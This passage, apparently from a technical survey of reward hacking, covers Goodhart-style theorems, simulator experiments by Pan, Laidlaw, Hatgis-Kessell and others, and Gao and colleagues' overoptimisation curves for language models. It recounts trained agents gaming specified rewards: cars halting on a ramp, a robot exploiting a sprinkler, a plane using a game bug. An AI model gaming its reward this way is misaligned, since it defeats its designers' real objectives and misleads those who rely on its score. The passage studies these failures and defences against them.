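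Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor changes only the distribution of errors, so true value rises exactly as it would if the developers had rewarded V itself with the same β. If V and X are both standard normal and β = 0.5, the average true value is 2 and the average score is 4. The error's only drawback is that the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 4 instead of 2.

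These results also hold without KL divergence. Suppose an engineer accepts any option that scores above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. The average true value of the accepted options returns to the average for all options when the error's tail is heavy and much thicker than the true value's. It grows without limit when the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit. Both proofs require the error and the true value to be independent, and they use slightly stricter definitions of heavy and light tails. Laplace errors fall between the two cases because their tails are exponential.

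### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's rewards for random token strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify because an outlier could be a sign of a heavy tail.

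Random samples rarely contain the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find prompts that break a model's safeguards. The best string they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points of average reward at a KL divergence of about 13.

This is decent evidence that the two models' rewards have light tails, but both models are small and old by current standards. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. The distribution of rewards is also only indirect evidence about the errors, although Kwa and colleagues think heavy-tailed errors are unlikely to produce light-tailed rewards.

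A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a highest possible reward, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense, but they can behave as if they were over the range that matters. For rewards with a maximum, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead uses a measure based on how densely answers cluster near the top. Developers could also impose a maximum, since the heavy-tail theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. For example, if a trading program's rewards were cut off at some level, a huge loss could receive the same reward as an even larger one.

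### When the error depends on the true value

The least realistic assumption in these theorems is that errors are independent of true value. If reward models had light-tailed, independent errors, more optimisation would not reduce true value, but it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on true value, although they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

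A small change to the example of good and bad answers produces the decline. Suppose all errors are normally distributed, but their standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 1.5 for bad ones, perhaps because the reward model was trained on fewer bad answers of each kind. A good answer still outscores a bad one 71% of the time. At a score of 2, the chance that the answer is good is 69%, but at a score of 5 it is only 12%, because bad answers get very high scores more often than good ones do.

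| Number of answers, n | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the highest-scoring answer is good | 50% | 61% | 64% | 56% | 43% | 21% |

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that this rise and fall occurs whenever both kinds of score are normal and wrong answers have the lower average but the larger spread. The averages matter most when n is small and the spreads when n is large. If right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

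n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

In this example, n* is about 7, which happens to be close to the peak. Yano and colleagues present n* only as a rough scale for the best n.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the true value, ever stronger selection drives the true value towards the level where the spread is largest. If that level is below average, strong selection does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations, selection reduced true value even though the score had a rank accuracy of 0.83. Across 65 combinations of real task and learned reward model, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. However, the study used only 32 answers per prompt, so faults in the top 1% of scores would hardly have shown up.

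Even when the error averages zero at every level of true value, selecting harder can stop increasing true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a mediocre option with a large error, so the average true value of the selected options approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the better options between −1 and 1.

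El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The score's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thicker where true value is lower. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value falls without limit. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal this problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true value and the error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and any covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is then approximately

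m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which makes this fraction positive, and conclude that dependence does no harm when both tails are light. They call the result *benign* because true value keeps rising, even though its correlation with the score among the top options approaches zero.

Without that assumption, the same formula allows selection to lower true value. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so options that score around 8 have a true value of about −2. But the covariance between the score and the true value is a + c = −0.5, so the score was misleading before any selection. If the variables are jointly normal, expected true value cannot rise and then fall as the score increases, because it changes by the same amount for each extra point. The decline in the example of good and bad answers required unequal spreads.

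Majka and El-Mhamdi also study errors that follow a power law and are largest for options with a low true value. Strong selection then drives the true value of the selected options to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a thinner tail is not always safer when errors depend on true value.

Such dependence can arise because a system changes what it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The test used to choose among versions of the system underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions, test score and true value had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest test score had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems.

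### When the score leaves something out

Leaving something out of a reward also makes the error depend on the true value. A system with limited resources can raise its score by taking them from whatever the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when this must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The specified reward depends on only some of the attributes. The system keeps changing the world in any feasible way that raises this reward until it reaches the maximum. If there is no maximum, it continues forever.

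Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a true value of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a true value of 14.1.

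Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and the system always keeps the two members of each pair equal.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward is a good guide, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the system gives up little to increase them. It then gives up more for each further gain, and the last 0.14 points of score lower true value by 1.9 points. Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry of visit counts to explain a similar rise and fall of true value in sequential decisions.

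Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could take a little more from it and use that to increase an attribute that earns reward. This need not leave people worse off than before. If all four attributes had started at 2, with most resources unused, the true value would have risen from 8 to 14.1.

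Their main theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. It concerns the set of feasible states whose true value is at least some level u. If this set is *compact* for every u, which here means that it contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity, then optimising any incomplete reward can push the true value down to any level, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, then some incomplete reward can be optimised in a way that keeps returning to states worth at least u. Roughly, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.

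Two examples with only two attributes, x and y, where x + y cannot exceed 0, show what the condition requires. If the true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), each attribute matters more as it becomes scarcer, and the set is compact. The best state is x = y = 0, with a true value of −2. A system rewarded only for x could reach x = 10 and y = −10, where the true value is about −22,000. If the true value is instead x + y, the set is an infinite strip and not compact. The system can raise x and lower y without limit while the true value stays at 0.

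The theorem assumes that no amount of one thing can make up for losing another, and that the attributes missing from the reward can decline a great deal. Both assumptions are plausible for things like health or trust, but not for every detail a designer omits. The model also assumes that the missing attributes only compete with the rewarded ones for resources. If community well-being brought in more revenue, for example, a reward for revenue would partly protect well-being.

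Two remedies also follow from the model. A system that holds the missing attributes at their current levels cannot cause this kind of harm, but this requires a way to protect things the reward does not mention. The designers can also change the reward as the system works, always rewarding the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would add most to the true value. In the recommender example, they would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that adjusting the reward this way improves the outcome if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

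Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a broader explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They argue that a reward model or automatic test compresses many human concerns into one number, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever output is easier to produce, and when developers update the policy and its evaluator together, the two may develop shared blind spots. The hypothesis is a conjecture that organises known cases, and the survey does not use it to derive how much true value a given compression loses or when selection becomes harmful. Compression alone cannot be the cause, because a perfect optimiser does no harm if the designers want every output that gets the top score, however much detail the score discards. The claim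 about shared blind spots goes further than the theorems on error tails and missing attributes, most of which assume that the score stays fixed while the policy changes.

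## Experiments with simulated agents

In a simulator, researchers can define both the specified reward and the true objective, then train an agent on the first and evaluate it on the second. Karwowski and colleagues did this in environments small enough to calculate every return. They counted how often the true return rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased, and proposed an explanation that we can compare with experiments in larger simulators.

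### Random rewards in small environments

The researchers measure how far R̂ is from R* with a distance of the kind described in *STARC*. They treat each reward function as a vector in the space of visit counts, remove any potential-based shaping, and measure the angle between the two vectors. At 0°, the rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. For the boat that can finish, circle or return to harbour, with 2 points per lap, the angle is about 18° when γ = 0.7 and about 17° when γ = 0.9.

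To vary optimisation pressure, they calculated policies with different amounts of randomness. Training an agent for longer would also increase the pressure, but a drop in true return might then be due to a fault in the training. They used two methods. The first adds α times the entropy of the action choice, a measure of its randomness, to the reward at every step and finds the best policy for the total. The second calculates each action's value, assuming optimal play afterwards, and chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(value/α). Both methods choose almost uniformly at random when α is large, and approach an optimal policy for R̂ as α approaches zero.

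To measure the damage, they rescaled true returns so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then took the highest true return at any pressure and subtracted the true return at full pressure. If more pressure always helps, this drop is zero.

The experiments used four kinds of environment: plain grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, environments of up to 512 states with random transitions, and branching trees. In each environment, the experiments mixed a random true reward with an unrelated random reward in ten proportions to get specified rewards at a range of angles to the true reward. They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and the share of rewards that were zero. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

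That rate depends on the mix of environments, and more than a third of the data points came from environments with random transitions. It also counts every drop, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones. The rate doesn't estimate how often a reward written by an engineer will fail, since engineers don't mix their objective with random numbers. But random rewards in ordinary small environments produce the rise and fall fairly often, so it doesn't require an unusual construction.

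In follow-up tests, larger angles were associated with larger drops, and the true return peaked later when the two rewards were closer together. But the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in drop size. Higher discount factors were also very weakly associated with larger drops, and the number of states made no detectable difference.

### Why the true return turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop by following the optimiser's path through the polytope of visit counts. If the optimiser starts from a policy with a nonzero chance of taking each action in every state, the policy's visit counts lie in the polytope's interior, where small changes in any direction are possible. The quickest way to raise the specified return is then to move in the direction of R̂, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°.

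Eventually the visit count of some action reaches zero and cannot fall further. The path has then reached the boundary of the polytope, and the optimiser has to follow that boundary in a direction that still raises the specified return. The new direction may raise or lower the true return.

We can trace this for the boat, starting from the novice crew that chooses each of the three actions with equal probability.

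| Point on the path | Specified / true return, γ = 0.7 | Specified / true return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice crew | 5.2 / 4.8 | 5.7 / 5.2 |
| Boat no longer returns to harbour | 9.5 / 8.6 | 10.6 / 9.4 |
| End of the path | 10 / 10 | 20 / 0 |

At first the optimiser mostly replaces returning to harbour with finishing, which raises both the specified and the true return. Once the policy no longer returns to harbour, the optimiser can only trade finishing against circling. With γ = 0.7, finishing earns more specified points, so the optimiser settles on the policy the designers want. With γ = 0.9, circling earns more, and the designers lose the whole value of the race.

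The angle between the rewards is nearly the same in the two cases, but the edge has a different direction. With γ = 0.9, the direction perpendicular to the edge falls between the two rewards, 8° from R̂ and 9° from R*, so moving along the edge raises one return and lowers the other. With γ = 0.7, both rewards lie on the same side of the perpendicular, so both returns rise. The size of the drop also depends on the shape of the polytope, which is probably why the angle predicted it so poorly in the experiment.

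A larger environment has many more edges and faces, and each time the path meets one, it changes direction and may start to lower the true return. The risk also grows along the path, because the researchers prove that the specified return gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. Later stretches therefore run closer to a right angle with R̂, and a reward only slightly different from R̂ can decline along them.

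The proof concerns steepest ascent, which always changes the visit counts in the direction that raises the specified return fastest. The researchers expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path. That is plausible for their small environments, where they could plot the paths, but less certain for neural networks, because training adjusts a network's weights and a small change in the weights can change the visit counts a lot.

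### Stopping before the turn

If designers know that R* is within some angle θ of R̂, they can stop before any reward within that angle starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that when a policy changes from A to B, some reward within θ of R̂ prefers A exactly when

(gain in specified return) / (distance between the visit counts) < sin θ · ‖R̂‖.

Here ‖R̂‖ is the length of the arrow for R̂ after shaping is removed. The rule is to stop as soon as the next step would satisfy this inequality.

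For the boat with γ = 0.9, ‖R̂‖ is 7.2 and the right-hand side is 2.1. The first stretch gains 7.2 specified points per unit of distance, so the optimiser continues. The second would gain only 1.0, so the optimiser stops at the edge, with a true return of 9.4. With γ = 0.7, the right-hand side is 2.2 and the second stretch would again gain about 1.0, so the optimiser stops at the edge with a true return of 8.6, although continuing would have given 10. The rule uses only R̂ and the angle, so it has to allow for the worst true reward at that angle.

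In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up a substantial share of the true return. The average loss was about 10% in the environments with random transitions, 20% in the trees, 30% or 41% in the plain grids, depending on how the researchers drew the rewards, and 44% in the grids with a cliff. Losses varied widely around these averages, and the median in the environments with random transitions was only about 0.1%.

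These losses are unsurprising, since about four in five cases had no drop to prevent. Among the cases with a drop, a fitted line suggests that stopping early helped on average only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the full range of true returns, although the line explained just 23% of the variation.

The researchers had written both rewards, so they could calculate θ. A designer would have to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements, and if the estimate is too low, the drop can be as large as it would be without the rule. The researchers suggest treating the stopping point as a signal to gather more information about R* before continuing. They prove that this leads to the best true policy if the information becomes accurate enough, but they report no experiment testing it.

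### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks in four larger simulators, with rewards that a designer might actually write. The first simulates road traffic with some self-driving cars. The second simulates a COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, where the agent tightens or relaxes social distancing. The third is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. The fourth simulates the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the agent gives the patient insulin.

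The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards of three types. A *misweighting* includes the right concerns but weights them incorrectly. An *ontological* error uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, and a *scope* error measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. The table shows how the true return changed as the networks grew.

| Simulator | Flaw in the specified reward | Type | True return fell? | Sudden change? |
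|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
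| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the traffic case that rewards average speed, cars on a ramp must merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls the acceleration of the self-driving cars and observes only the positions and speeds of those cars and the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The designers want short commutes and reward a high average speed across all cars, which seems nearly equivalent. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp and never merged.

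Stopping on the ramp raises the average speed because the average counts every car equally and most cars are already on the highway. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If merging slows all of them to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80. If the 2 ramp cars stand still and the 18 highway cars travel at 100, the average is 90. The specified return goes up, but the people on the ramp never get to work, so the average commuting time rises sharply.

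In four of the five cases in which the true return fell, the behaviour changed abruptly once the networks passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. Engineers who tested a series of small networks and extrapolated the trend would have expected continued good behaviour. We would expect an abrupt change if the best available policy jumps from one corner of the polytope to another, though the change is not direct evidence for that explanation. A larger network can represent policies that a smaller one cannot, so increasing the size changes the set of available policies as well as the strength of the optimisation.

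The researchers checked their results by varying an agent's power in three ways other than network size. On Riverraid, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true return first rose with the specified return and then fell as they trained the agent for longer. The table lists no fall for this reward, so the total of five seems to depend on measuring power by network size.

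The agent in the traffic simulator got finer control over acceleration, and the agent in the epidemic simulator got better information from testing more people. In both, the true return fell (only slightly in the epidemic) while the specified return stayed about the same, so the agents did not gain specified reward by sacrificing the true objective. It seems more likely that many policies earned similar specified returns, and that the extra precision or information led training to one with a lower true return.

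More capable agents sometimes did better on both rewards. In the other Riverraid case, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true return. Larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both returns rose even though the specified reward discouraged destroying enemies, which also earns points. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high specified reward for surviving without shooting.

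Pan and colleagues also asked whether hacking occurred only because the specified and true rewards were weakly related. Over 30 runs of each policy they tested, the two returns usually had a strong positive correlation, even when the true return fell. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents at the start of training, and it was negative only for average speed in the merging simulator. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speeds clearly went with shorter commuting times in that simulator when the cars followed a standard model of human driving. They compared rewards at individual moments instead of over whole runs, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, whether average speed looks like a good proxy for commuting time seems to depend on how the cars are driven.

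Finally, the researchers tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared how an unknown policy and a trusted one would act in the same situations. In the merging case, two detectors that averaged the difference over a run rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, close to chance. A detector based on the range of the differences did so 71% of the time. Every detector they listed scored below 60% on at least one task.

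### Penalising actions or visit counts

Comparing actions can miss a bad policy, partly because small differences accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from the glucose simulator, where the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes and the specified reward favours saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time looks almost identical at any single decision, but after many decisions the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

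If hacking happens when a policy reaches situations where the two rewards no longer agree, penalizing changes in visit counts should prevent it better than penalizing changes in actions. The theory supports this, because the researchers' formula for how much a policy change can reduce true return uses χ², which measures how far the visit counts have moved. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a similar guarantee.

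A designer can compare two policies' actions directly, but a large simulator has too many situations to list how often each policy visits each one. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the ratio between the two policies' visit counts. They subtracted a penalty based on this ratio from the specified reward, updated the policy, retrained the discriminator and repeated the process.

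They tested this on the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators and on a small grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which a robot waters tomatoes. The grid contains a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered to a robot standing in it, so the robot earns specified reward without watering anything. The table gives the median true return over five runs (higher is better). Both kinds of penalty use χ².

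| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Specified reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| With penalty on changed actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| With penalty on changed visit counts | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

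Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference policy. Both penalties prevented this, but in the epidemic and glucose simulators the penalty on actions left the agent no better than the policy it started from. The penalty on visit counts improved the agent in every simulator, and the difference was largest for glucose, where the researchers had shown how small changes in dose accumulate. This is good evidence for their account of where the harm comes from.

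Agents trained with the visit-count penalty improved on the reference policy about 84% as much as agents trained on the true reward in traffic and 86% as much in glucose, but only 11% as much in the epidemic. An agent that has to stay near the reference policy cannot discover a very different and much better one. In the tomato world, the agent trained with the penalty even beat the one trained on the true reward, which had evidently not found the best policy.

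The researchers also tried KL divergence in place of χ². If a policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference policy, each visit adds 4.6 to the KL divergence but 99 to χ², so χ² penalises large departures far more heavily. χ² usually did as well as KL or better, though the best result in the epidemic simulation, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state visits alone. In the traffic simulation, the same penalty had a respectable median of −1.34 thousand but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

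All these figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true return. Designers who can't measure the true return could not choose the strength that way. The theory recommends a strength, but this depends on the correlation between the two rewards, which designers would have to estimate.

### Repairing the reward

A penalty leaves the faulty reward in place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead correct the reward, and they tested their method in the same four environments. In each round, a judge compares runs of the current policy with runs of the reference policy. The method learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons, then trains a new policy on the corrected reward.

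When a judge prefers the reference policy's run but the specified reward favours the other, the method can raise the reward for the better run or lower it for the worse one. It is designed to favour lowering, and to change the reward as little as possible where it already ranks runs as the judge does. The researchers reason that most harmful errors make bad behaviour look too good, as the sprinkler does. In the formula for regret, one harmful kind of error is overvaluing the policy that is best under the specified reward, and comparing the current version of that policy with a better one is a direct way to find such errors.

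A program with access to the true reward, rather than people, generated the judgements, with some randomness. Each round required 361 comparisons each for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the epidemic. The researchers admit that real experts could hardly make that many.

The repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four environments, with three runs in each. After only two corrections, these policies performed much better than those from every alternative method, except in the traffic environment, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. In the other three environments, the repair method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round.

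One alternative, learning a reward from scratch, failed in the tomato world, where a robot should earn a point only the first time it waters each plant. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave points whenever the robot entered a square with a tomato, because runs that visited more of these squares had always won. The resulting policy stayed in a single tomato square and kept collecting points, much as the CoastRunners boat kept hitting the same targets. The learned reward was accurate for the runs it had been trained on, but none of them had behaved this way.

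Another method corrected the original reward but compared the current policy's runs only with each other. All these runs headed for the sprinkler, and the best ones happened to pass a few tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for those few plants, and the robot never explored the top half of the grid. Removing the preference for lowering rewards caused a similar problem, because the correction then overvalued the behavior of the reference policy, which watered only some of the plants.

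The researchers also trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had while making the repairs. The true return held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic simulations, but it eventually fell in the glucose simulation. The glucose repair had removed the errors that policies could exploit after the shorter training, but with longer training they exploited others.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

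Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the specified reward has correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst-case true reward consistent with that assumption. Karwowski and colleagues had derived a similar objective that limits the angle between the two rewards instead of specifying their correlation.

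To find the worst case, we can rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then r times the specified reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Nothing else is known about the remainder, so in the worst case it is lowest where the new policy has most increased its visits. If g is the new policy's gain in average specified reward, the guaranteed gain in average true reward is

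r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

This bound is slightly tighter than the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues. When the boat's novice crew switches to finishing at once with γ = 0.7, the bound guarantees a gain of 3.2 points instead of 3.0. It allows a loss of up to 5.4 points instead of 5.5 when the crew switches to circling forever.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on this objective in the same four environments and on a language-model task, with five runs in each, and compared them with policies trained using the visit-count penalty. The policies trained on the new objective had the best average worst-case return, and their true returns were competitive. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. It performed best when that assumption held, but less well when the true reward included features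 it had not been trained on.

The method's high worst-case score is unsurprising, because the method was designed to maximise it. In a fairer test on the traffic and epidemic simulators, the researchers kept the policies fixed and graded them on 1,000 randomly weighted rewards at each of several correlations. The main version had the highest average and the lowest variation over a wide range of correlations, including values other than the one used in training.

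The visit-count penalty also had a practical weakness. It should grow without limit when a policy goes somewhere the reference policy never goes, but the original discriminator had received too little training to recognise such places, and the policies still visited some of them. Training the discriminator for longer, without changing the penalty, reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return. Part of the new method's advantage over the original version may therefore come from a better discriminator, although the new method also beat the version with the extra training.

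Choosing r remains difficult. The researchers tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for tomatoes. This method doesn't require the true reward, unlike the way Laidlaw and colleagues chose their penalty strength. But the guarantee applies only if the true reward has the assumed correlation, and picking the r with the best worst-case return cannot establish that it does.

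### The limits of the shared simulators

The three studies of penalties, repair and worst-case training all use the tomato world and simulators from Pan and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used its own environments. Researchers also chose these environments because hacking occurs in them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened the training to save time, then checked that the original rewards still led to hacking. In the tomato world, they had to start from a random policy because an agent that started from the reference policy did not hack the reward. Experiments set up this way can compare remedies, but they can't show how often a new reward would need one.

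Each of the nine flaws is simple enough to describe in a few words, such as "political cost left out", but a reward model trained on human judgements may have thousands of small errors that nobody can name. Random mixtures of two rewards do not closely resemble those errors either. The simulated agents could accelerate cars or adjust doses, but they could not alter the program that calculated their reward, so these results have little bearing on reward tampering.

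What counts as hacking also depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues made the patient's health risk the specified reward and the cost of treatment the true one. Their larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but spent more on extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, than they saved on emergency visits, at $1,350 each, so safer treatment lowered the true return. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, so in their version the agent that economised on insulin was hacking its reward.

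## Experiments with language models and learned reward models

The theorems about error tails predict how strong selection affects true value, but only for an assumed distribution of errors. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. They needed far more judgements than people could provide, so they used a large reward model instead.

This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its score served as the true objective. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Each smaller model's score then served as the specified reward for a policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained to imitate human-written answers. The researchers optimised the policy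 either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest specified reward.

### The two curves

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The researchers set the initial policy's average gold score to 0 and measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. They then fitted a curve to each method:

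best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gains and β how quickly further optimisation erodes them. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β times that distance, and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers acknowledge that the second formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

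In best-of-n selection, the number of samples determines the KL divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 11.0 − 1.0 = 10.0 for n = 60,000, so drawing 60 times as many answers increases d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The researchers chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. The formula held there, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

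The decline can be very gradual. If a best-of-n curve peaks at n = 100, the formula gives a gold score of 92% of its peak at n = 1,000 and 56% at n = 60,000. The score would fall back to its starting level at about n = 5 million.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much farther than selection does for a similar change in gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look more alike when compared at equal specified scores. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold score per point of specified score, but it eventually reached a higher peak.

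### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but β shrank, which makes the peak higher and later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, while training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve them.

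The reinforcement-learning curve also gives an estimate of how much the gold score improves when developers collect fresh judgements during training. Suppose they retrain the reward model k times, the policy moves d/k in each round, and α and β stay the same. The total gold score is then d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single round would give. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

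They also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it did not overoptimise more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its specified and gold scores was almost the same. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger networks had lower true returns for five of the nine flawed rewards.

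The difference may come from what the policies could do before optimisation. A larger network in the simulators may learn hacks that a smaller one could not represent, whereas both GPT-3 policies could already write a wide range of answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on a reward model works like Bayesian updating from the initial policy. If so, a larger policy may start with a more accurate model of human answers. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Pan and colleagues compared networks after training.

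Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but later evidence suggests the same conclusion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with a weak AI judge providing the reward. At all three sizes, about 39% of the judge's newly awarded credits were wrong early in training, and this share later rose by about 25 percentage points.

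### KL penalties in practice

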